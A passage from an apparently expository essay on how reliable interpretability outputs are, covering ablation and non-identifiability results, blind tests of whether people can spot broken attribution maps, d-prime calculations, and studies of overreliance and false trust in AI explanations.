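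Information can also be spread so widely that no single part of a model seems to matter. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in one layer of GPT-2 for directions that encode the order of the names. Patching along those directions never changed an answer in the predicted way, but patching along a direction in the heads' combined output did so for about 48% of answers.

In Munigety's result, GPT-2 still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences without fifteen name features. The features may therefore not matter, or other parts of the model may have compensated. A researcher can check which is true by removing larger groups together, or by holding later parts at their values from the normal run so that they can't react. Forcing a part to the opposite value can reveal more than deleting it. Until someone has run such tests, an ablation without effect is only weak evidence against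 an explanation. Developers who delete one feature to remove a dangerous behaviour may also find that the behaviour remains.

### Too many explanations that fit

Even when interventions succeed, many explanations can remain possible, a problem called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

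The network was small enough for the researchers to list its possible sub-networks. They found 85 that gave the right answer on every test. On average, the units in each one could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where patching had exactly the effects expected under one of them. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

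These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. They also consider only explanations made of logic gates. Widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of sub-network explanations from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. So it's unclear what happens in a large language model, but there is no good reason to assume the problem disappears.

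A more flexible search makes it even easier to find an explanation that fits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the search for a direction with a reversible neural network that translates activations into new numbers. They swapped some of these numbers between two inputs, translated the result back and let the model continue. When the translation was complex enough, the effects of these swaps perfectly matched the predictions of a simple algorithm for the Mary and John task, even in Pythia models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so they weren't using the algorithm. The translating network had enough capacity to produce the match on its own, much as a large probe can memorise its labels.

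Sutter and colleagues also prove that such a translation exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network already solves the task.

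The last assumption excludes the random models, so the result for them comes from experiments, not from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the translation from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. The learned translations failed when the test sentences contained new names. Limiting the search to straight directions helps, since these came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But this assumes that the model stores the information along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

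### Interventions that carry more weight

Suppose someone tells the hospital's overseer that a direction in the model records whether a message came from the phone app. Before any test, the overseer should write down which messages, and roughly how many, will change from routine to urgent when the direction changes, and what will stay the same. Otherwise almost any change in behaviour can seem to fit the explanation afterwards.

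The overseer also needs to know what an arbitrary change of the same size would do. Suppose steering along the direction moves 30 of 100 messages from routine to urgent. The overseer repeats the test with 99 random directions of equal length, and 12 of them move at least 30 messages. By the formula used earlier for random networks, p = (12 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.13, so the result is unremarkable. Random directions may be too weak a comparison, because most of them have little to do with how activations normally vary. Differences between the activations for pairs of ordinary messages, rescaled to the same length, are a stricter comparison. If a search produced the direction, the overseer should also run the search on a copy of that part of the model with random weights. Makelov and colleagues' search succeeded there too.

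New inputs should vary the department, symptoms and format of the messages as well as the wording. This would expose a direction that only works for the examples used to find it. It may also reveal side effects, since Grant and colleagues show that an intervention can look harmless in one context and produce an unrelated answer in another.

Several interventions are more convincing than one if they would fail for different reasons, so trying three strengths of the same steering vector adds little. Patching the whole part would have exposed the misleading direction in the Eiffel Tower example, and ablating groups of parts guards against being misled by redundancy. The overseer can also delete "Sent from mobile" from real messages instead of editing the activations. Many ordinary messages lack that line, so deleting it is unlikely to activate a pathway that the model never normally uses.

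## Testing whether readers can tell a sound output from a broken one

Few overseers will have time to run interventions for every output. Usually they will read the output and decide whether to believe it, so an organisation needs to know how often its readers would notice a broken one. It can test this by giving them outputs already known to be sound or broken. Several research groups have run similar tests, mostly with heat maps of photographs, and the readers rarely did well.

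Such a test can use a faulty model or a faulty output, and the correct response differs between the two. If the hospital's model relies on "Sent from mobile" and the map highlights those words, a reader should trust the map and reject the model. If the model relies on those words but the map highlights "chest pain", the reader should reject the map. Most published studies used faulty models.

### Quality testers for dog classifiers

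For the 2020 study of model faults, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, over 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw four dog photographs at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and an attribution map. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The maps came from the gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

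| Model | Median rating with gradient maps | With SmoothGrad | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as beagles in a canyon | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random breed labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Final layer reset to random weights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sound, but shown breeds it had not learned | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

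The paper shows the ratings for the last two conditions only in a chart, but reports that participants rejected the model in both. The stated median of 2 for SmoothGrad maps of the model with random labels may be wrong, though the ratings are low either way. The appendix gives their average as 1.31, and a median of 2 on this scale requires an average of at least 1.5.

Participants rejected the models in the last three rows mainly because of their predictions and rarely mentioned the maps. Anyone who can tell a pug from a beagle could easily see that the model had named the wrong breed. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

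The background fault was harder to spot. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones, so the model presumably named most breeds correctly, and the maps were the main clue. Most participants said the maps did not highlight what they expected, but they rejected this model much less decisively than the others. The average rating fell from 3.88 for the sound model to 2.35 for the faulty one with gradient maps, and from 3.77 to 1.98 with SmoothGrad. With integrated gradients it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05. Two of the three kinds of map therefore probably helped with this fault, but it is unclear how much, because the study had no group that saw only the predictions.

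### Whether the maps contained a clue

People can miss a fault because the output contains no trace of it, or because they don't recognise the trace. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, separate these causes by training a neural network to do the participants' task with the same information. They recreated the dog classifier with random labels, and the network trained to detect the fault was right 50 to 65% of the time with the photographs and maps, and over 95% with the photographs and predicted breeds. The participants who ignored the maps were therefore using the better evidence.

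A network can miss a clue that exists, but another result also suggests that there is none. When Adebayo and colleagues gave some training pictures of birds and dogs the wrong label, the maps for those pictures hardly changed. Their similarity to the maps produced with correct labels was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Chen and colleagues could not repeat the Adebayo team's test for the background fault because the original code was unavailable.

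In another task, the clue was present but people often missed it. Some of the models, which predicted people's incomes, had learned from data in which the average age, 38, replaced the real ages of some high earners. In an earlier study, 4 of 11 data scientists noticed this problem when asked to look for faults using interpretability tools. Chen and colleagues gave the task to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. After 15 practice questions with feedback, each worker judged whether 15 more models had the fault, and about half of them did.

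| Information shown | Network's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 100% | 67.4% |
| Scores from a GAM, a model that adds up a separate effect for each input | 100% | 64.4% |
| Scores from LIME, which imitates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

These figures are rough because each row covers only 20 people. SHAP and the GAM clearly helped, but people still missed a fault that the network could detect every time from the same scores. Better training or a better display might help people catch it more often. Neither would help much with the maps of the mislabelled dog classifier, because even the network found so little in them.

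### Faults that nobody has mentioned

An overseer usually doesn't know in advance what might be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and asked 200 people, including 30 machine learning researchers and 21 practitioners, to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on such signals.

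Besides the predictions, some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training pictures that most influenced the answer, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user has chosen. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
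|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers correctly conclude that no group rejected the faulty model without a warning, and that only TCAV users rejected it when warned. But without a warning, people who saw any kind of explanation rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. The explanations made people less sure, and an unsure overseer might at least ask for more tests.

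The methods also limit what a reader can find. TCAV scores only the concepts that someone thought to test, and a map can reveal reliance on a tag only if the picture contains the tag. Maps also often highlighted the tag when the researchers added it to pictures and gave them to models that did not rely on it. The similarity of these maps to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. A reader who has learned to look for tags may therefore reject a sound model, so a test of readers has to count sound models rejected as well as broken models accepted.

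*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares explanations from models with and without a spurious correlation, and argues that some methods may be effective at detecting the fault even when nobody knows about it in advance. The explanations may well contain the necessary information, but an overseer seldom has a sound version of the same model for comparison, and a reader may not notice a difference that a program can measure.

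### Hiding the answers

It is hard to test whether people can use a model's explanations if they can judge the model by its answers. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) avoided this by using photographs of bird species that few people can identify and leaving out the predicted names. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. When shown GradCAM maps, people believed 72.4% of the model's correct predictions and 67.2% of its incorrect ones. The model was wrong on some photographs, but nobody had broken the maps, so the result measures how often people accept wrong answers rather than how well they spot broken outputs.

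People did better in another task, where they compared four maps of the same photograph, each for a different species, and had to pick the one for the right species. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's answer was right, but 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. The comparison probably helped them find the species the model favoured, which is useful only if the model is right.

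*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how *HIVE* tested models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people judge very differently. They also saw the evidence in a different arrangement from the one the model uses, without the strength of each match. The criticism applies less to the heat maps, but it is a good reason to ask simple questions and show outputs exactly as readers would see them at work.

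### Experienced users

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which both machine learning practitioners and lay people trusted interpretability tools too much and misjudged the data and the model. In their own preregistered experiment, 119 practitioners answered questions about a data set and a model. Those with interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them and were 17% less accurate. A tool that seems to answer the question may discourage people from checking the data themselves.

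Studies since 2020 have improved the experiments by adding groups that saw no explanations, hiding the answers and recruiting practitioners, but they still did not show that readers could use the tools reliably. Naqvi et al. (2026) describe interpretability tools as having had "mixed success in practice".

### Why ratings of trust are not enough

Readers can report the most trust in less accurate models, so asking how much they trust an output is no substitute for a test with known answers, though it would be easier. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from models trained in three ways, two of which used pictures deliberately altered to mislead the model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand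 the decision, and whether it made them trust the model's answer.

| Training | Accuracy on pictures of clothing | Accuracy on small photographs | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| With altered pictures | 79.9% | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| With altered pictures and internal smoothing | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The most accurate models received the lowest trust, by more than a point, although their maps were not much less faithful than the others. All the gradient maps for these two data sets scored between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test that removes the highest-rated pixels and measures the effect on the model.

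On altered pictures of clothing, the ordinary model was right 9.5% of the time and the other two, which are much harder to fool, about 67%. Participants had no way of knowing this from the maps, so it does little to justify their trust. Their comments suggest that they judged the maps on plausibility, preferring those with little noise that matched the object. The study included no task with a right answer, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong map.

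### A blind test for an organisation's own readers

An organisation can test its readers by mixing outputs from intact and degraded models or tools and hiding which is which.

1. Train a classifier to separate the sound outputs from the broken ones, using only what the readers will see. If it fails, the readers will probably fail too, and the organisation may need a more informative output before it tests anyone.
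2. Break the output but keep the model's answer the same. For a map, run the tool on a copy of the model with random weights and display the result next to the intact model's answer. For a feature label, substitute the label of a feature on a related topic. For a written description, use one from a different passage on the same subject. If the answers differ, readers may judge by those, as the dog testers did.
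3. Include broken outputs that look right. Someone at the hospital could colour the words that a nurse would expect to matter, without consulting the model at all.
4. Show each case to a reader only once, with the sound output for half the readers and the broken one for the other half. The person who hands out the cases shouldn't know which are which.
5. Ask the question that readers face at work, such as "Would you rely on this output?", with yes or no as the answer. Ask for a reason as well, because it may show that they are using something other than the output.
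6. Don't describe the faults. A second round with a description will show how much readers depend on knowing what to look for.
7. To test whether readers can spot faulty models, use accurate outputs from sound and faulty models, and add a group that sees only the answers. If that group does as well as the others, the outputs contribute nothing.

The instructions need a trial run too. In one of Chen and colleagues' pilot studies, people saw importance scores for a piece of furniture's measurements and had to say whether making it longer would raise its predicted price. Many participants read in the instructions that a positive score means the measurement contributes to a high price, and concluded that a greater length would raise the price further, which doesn't follow. The researchers shortened the instructions so that people would learn from feedback instead.

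Suppose the hospital's readers accept 48 of 60 sound maps (80%) and 36 of 60 broken ones (60%). The 80% means little by itself, because a reader who accepts everything would score 100%. Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general willingness to say yes:

d′ = z(share of sound outputs accepted) − z(share of broken outputs accepted)

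Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. The calculation assumes that each output gives the reader an impression of soundness, that these impressions follow a bell curve of the same width for sound and broken outputs, and that the reader accepts anything above some threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. For the hospital,

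d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

A d′ of 0 means that readers can't tell the difference. At 0.59, a reader shown a sound and a broken map side by side would pick the sound one about 66% of the time. By the same formula, participants in *HIVE* who judged single predictions had a d′ between 0.04 and 0.53 for telling right answers from wrong ones, depending on the method and the pictures.

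A stricter reader who accepts 60% of the sound maps and 37% of the broken ones also has a d′ of 0.59. That reader lets fewer broken maps through but discards more sound ones. Warnings may often only make readers stricter. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the warning lowered TCAV users' median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 and of the sound one from 4 to 3. It seems to have made users more suspicious rather than better at telling the models apart, though medians are too coarse to be sure.

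Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. With 60 maps of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the hospital's d′ is about 0.48, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.07. Four times as many judgements would halve the margin if they were all independent, but repeated judgements by the same person are not entirely independent. If readers accept all or none of the maps of one kind, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total before calculating the share.

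The overall figure can also hide large differences between faults. Suppose the 60 broken maps were of three kinds, with 20 of each:

| How the hospital made the broken maps | Accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the tool on a copy with random weights | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1.68 |
| Ran the tool for the answer the model did not give | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0.17 |
| Coloured the words a nurse would expect to matter | 17 of 20 (85%) | −0.19 |

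These readers are good at spotting the output of a random network but apparently poor at everything else. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish 0.17 from −0.19. A clearly negative value would mean readers prefer the invented maps to the real ones, which could easily happen if the real maps highlight something odd like "Sent from mobile".

None of these acceptance rates is the rate of false trust, which also depends on how common broken outputs are in ordinary work.

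### Who has taken such tests

The participants in these studies were mostly students and lay people. On average, the *HIVE* participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Kaur et al. tested practitioners, but not people whose job is to decide whether a language model is safe to release. Nearly all the outputs were heat maps over images or importance scores for tables of data.

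No published study appears to have given professional auditors of language models a blind mixture of sound and broken feature labels, probe scores or written descriptions. Language models, not people, read the written descriptions in the work by Lek and colleagues and by Denamganaï. Auditors may do better than students because they know the tools and have more incentive to be careful, but the results for practitioners are a reason not to assume this. The test need not be expensive. One of the *HIVE* studies cost Kim, Meister and colleagues $70 for 50 participants. Auditors' time costs far more, but an AI developer that employs them already has the models and tools, and can break both to produce faulty outputs for the test.

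## Showing explanations without raising acceptance of wrong answers

Readers who can't tell a sound output from a faulty one could still decide well by ignoring both. An output does harm when it leads them to accept something wrong that they would otherwise reject. Most evidence on this comes from experiments in which people see an AI's answer with or without an explanation.

### Trust, reliance and false trust

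Trust is a feeling or belief about a system, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is an act. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) defines it as following an AI's recommendation. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Trust doesn't always predict reliance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

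How often people follow an AI's recommendations is also a poor guide to how good their decisions are. In Jakubik and colleagues' experiment, people decided on 12 loan applications, and the AI's recommendation was right for 8 of them. A person who followed 8 recommendations could get all 12 decisions right by following only the correct ones, or just 4 right by following all 4 wrong recommendations and rejecting 4 correct ones.

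Two other measures separate right answers from wrong ones:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

overreliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

Suppose a reader sees 10 right and 10 wrong answers, and accepts 9 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 6/15, or 40%. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers that are accepted, is 6/10, or 60%. A more cautious reader accepts 3 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. False trust is still 40%, but overreliance is only 20%. An overseer who knew only the false trust rates would miss that the first reader accepts three times as many wrong answers as the second.

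### Arguments for an answer, and arguments against it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both quantities using difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote these arguments afterwards.

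| Shown with the problem | Answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

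The last column is calculated from the false trust and the share of answers accepted. With the one-sided argument, people accepted 66.0% of all answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong, so they accepted wrong answers in 0.660 × 0.439 = 29% of all cases. Half of all answers were wrong, so people accepted 58% of the wrong ones.

By Palod and colleagues' own formula, false trust fell from 47.3% with the bare answer to 41.9% with reasoning traces and 43.9% with one-sided arguments, although they write that both increased it. They acknowledge in a footnote that false trust was highest with the answer alone, and suggest that participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is probably true, but it also means that the explanations gave participants information they could use to judge. The d′ measure used for the hospital's readers supports this, at 0.16 for the bare answer, 0.44 with the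 one-sided argument, 0.54 with arguments on both sides and 0.57 with the trace. People were therefore no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the two-sided display than with the trace. The two-sided display made them less willing to accept answers of either kind, which is still useful if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between 54% and 47% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, even if judgements by the same person are independent. The rise from 54% to 58% with a one-sided argument could easily be due to chance.

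Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to where an explanation came from and to whether the answer was right. They said that 83% of the one-sided arguments, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though the arguments came from a model that had no part in producing the answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

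### Accurate material that doesn't help

An explanation can mislead people even if everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

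The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus profiles of similar past candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. The extra material was accurate, but it did not reveal that the model used only race and gender.

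People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and followed its errors more often (89.3% compared with 75.3%). They rated their trust in the model at 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw least. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

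Correll and colleagues chose the extra material to mislead, so the study shows that accurate information can have this effect, not that it usually does. They displayed the similar candidates' real exam results rather than the model's predictions for them, which would be an easy choice to make by accident. The predictions could have exposed the pattern, because the model would have predicted that every Black man would fail.

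### Empty, random and wrong explanations

Some of an explanation's persuasive effect may not depend on its content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) draws on an experiment at a library copier. In that experiment, 60% of people let someone go first when the person gave no reason, and 93% did when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

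Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the 10 people who saw no explanation chose it. Four of the 10 who saw a real explanation did, as did 4 of the 10 who saw an empty one (that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm"). Trust ratings were also similar for the real and empty explanations, and mostly higher than with no explanation. The groups are very small, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 4 to 0 about 9% of the time. Choosing the salad was also not clearly wrong, since the mother wanted to lose weight.

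Random highlights are closer to a degraded attribution map. Lai and Tan report in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) that people trying to detect deception followed a model's predictions more often when the display highlighted words. Highlighting the same number of words at random also had a significant but smaller effect. The content of an explanation matters more when researchers measure learning. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people given useful explanations of chess puzzles did significantly better on tests than people given empty ones.

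Other experiments found that poor explanations reduced people's trust in a system or their estimate of its accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition, and that people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. With a moderately accurate classifier, random explanations produced the most mistrust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. These results may be compatible with the others if people lose trust when an explanation is obviously nonsense but accept one that looks reasonable.

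Expertise changes how people respond to a wrong explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and explanation. The AI was wrong about half of the 12 birds. When non-experts had been right and the AI then gave wrong advice, they kept their own answer at most 6% of the time. Experts kept theirs much more often. When the explanation was a set of pictures of similar birds, they kept their right answer 57% of the time if the explanation was wrong and 29% if it was correct. The experts seem to have taken a wrong explanation as a sign that the advice was also wrong. With explanations in words, the difference was small and went the other way.

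### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. They say people weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of doing the task themselves, against the benefit of being right. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not reduce overreliance because studying them took about as much effort as doing the task.

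Suppose someone loses 10 points for accepting a wrong answer, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. A check that catches every error then saves 2 points per answer on average. If the person would give up 3 points to avoid the effort of checking, it makes sense to accept everything. An explanation that reduces this effort to the equivalent of 1 point makes checking worthwhile. Raising the penalty to 20 points also does, because a check then saves 4 points on average.

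Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path had no clear effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, where finding the exit unaided was hard. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more than ones that were harder to check, such as written directions of the form "left, up, right". Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

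Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations rarely improve decisions because few of them let a person verify the answer. Highlighting words in a hospital message, for instance, does not show whether the message is urgent. A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it.

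### Choosing what to display, and when

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is a common suggestion, but it probably helps only people who know enough to defend their answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions with explanations from two AI systems and could change its answer. Overreliance was only 1.7%. The non-experts in Morrison and colleagues' study also answered first, but they gave up nearly all their right answers when the AI disagreed. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start. Answering first can also make people stubborn. When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

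Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question helped the trivia teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This fits the cost-benefit account, since a player can quickly compare a clue with the proposed answer. But the teams also trusted explanations because they contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. A display should therefore link each claim to relevant evidence, not just add quotations.

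Showing the explanation later may help professionals. Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. When they used AI to review work they had already done, their median performance in finding awakenings was about 30% better with a transparent system than with an opaque one. The transparent system and the later review both took more time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which design features that force people to think, such as a delay before the explanation, reduced overreliance but also reduced reliance on correct answers. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

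Developers should also test whether each part of a display is worth including. In a pilot study with 121 people, Jakubik and colleagues found that showing the predicted profit or loss from each loan decision made people follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong recommendations, although they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. A user survey could therefore favour the more harmful display. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing a real explanation with both an empty one and none, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

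### From answers to a model's internals

None of these experiments used probe scores, feature labels or written descriptions of activations. Most asked people whether an answer was right, which they can sometimes check against their own knowledge. An overseer reading an interpretability output has to judge a claim about the model, and common sense is a much weaker check on that.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation. The researchers showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one short section was a peak or a dip. Random peaks and dips elsewhere made that section hard to find, so people needed a heat map that marked where the AI had supposedly looked. The researchers placed the marked region so that it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, without changing the maps'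 style. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a map that was 70% correct was almost useless. The gap between 100% and 85% is too uncertain to interpret. In an exploratory analysis, people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well those people predicted the AI only when the maps were fully correct. With the degraded maps, asking people how well they understood the AI would not have identified those who misunderstood it. Even with fully correct maps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used.

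Explanations may reduce acceptance of wrong answers when they come from models designed to be readable. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested models that first detect a few named concepts, such as time pressure in an email, and then calculate the answer from those concepts alone. When such a model misjudged whether an email was fraudulent, people who saw the concepts accepted the wrong answer 32% of the time, compared with 45% for people who saw only the answer. A similar study with birds found no significant difference of this kind. In the email study, the concepts determined the model's answer and readers could check them against the email, neither of which is usually true of feature labels.

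Adding persuasive material would probably also lead readers to accept more wrong claims about a model's internals, because readers have less to check those claims against. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, especially among professional auditors.

Making outputs easy to check can help only if the display includes something to check. The hospital could show each map with the number of answers that changed when staff deleted the highlighted words and the number that changed when they deleted other words. A feature label could appear with passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature, and a written description could appear with a list of its claims that the source text contradicts. These additions give readers evidence against the output as well as for it, with little extra effort. An organisation could use the blind test described earlier to find out whether they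 help its own readers.

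## Estimating how often a convincing output is wrong

A blind test shows how often readers accept broken outputs, but an overseer looking at one convincing output needs to know how likely that output is to be wrong. No single figure exists, because the chance depends on the tool, the model, how the overseer came across the output, and the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong. Published studies measure related things, such as the share of claims that lack support, of features triggered by surface cues, of null outputs that score well, or of accepted answers that are wrong.

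### What the published rates count

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that already looked good. GPT-4 had written the labels for neurons, the individual units of a network, in the model GPT-2 XL. The researchers sampled 300 labels with a score of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons had reached. A language model then wrote sentences containing words that each label covers, and the neurons were active on 64% of them.

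| Counted as a failure | Rate | Out of | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature without an adequate label | 49–55% | All 16,384 features of one autoencoder | Gemma-2-9B, extrapolated from about 100 verdicts per expert | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claim that the source text contradicts or does not support | 76–93% | Claims that a language model could assess | Written descriptions from four released autoencoders | Lek and colleagues, 2026 |
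| Incoherent feature that passes a rule based on scores | 58% | Incoherent features in a reference set of 233 | Gemma-2-9B | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| Label score above 0.7 for a largely random activity pattern | About 30% | Sampled features of an autoencoder with a frozen encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 |
| Feature that a few inserted words activate at least slightly | 45–90% | The 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text | 14 combinations of model, layer and data | Ma and colleagues, 2026 |
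| Sentence that fits the label but leaves the neuron inactive | 36% | Sentences written to fit 300 high-scoring labels | GPT-2 XL | Huang and colleagues, 2023 |
| Wrong answer | 41–47% | Answers that people accepted, when half of all answers were wrong | Exam problems | Palod and colleagues, 2026 |

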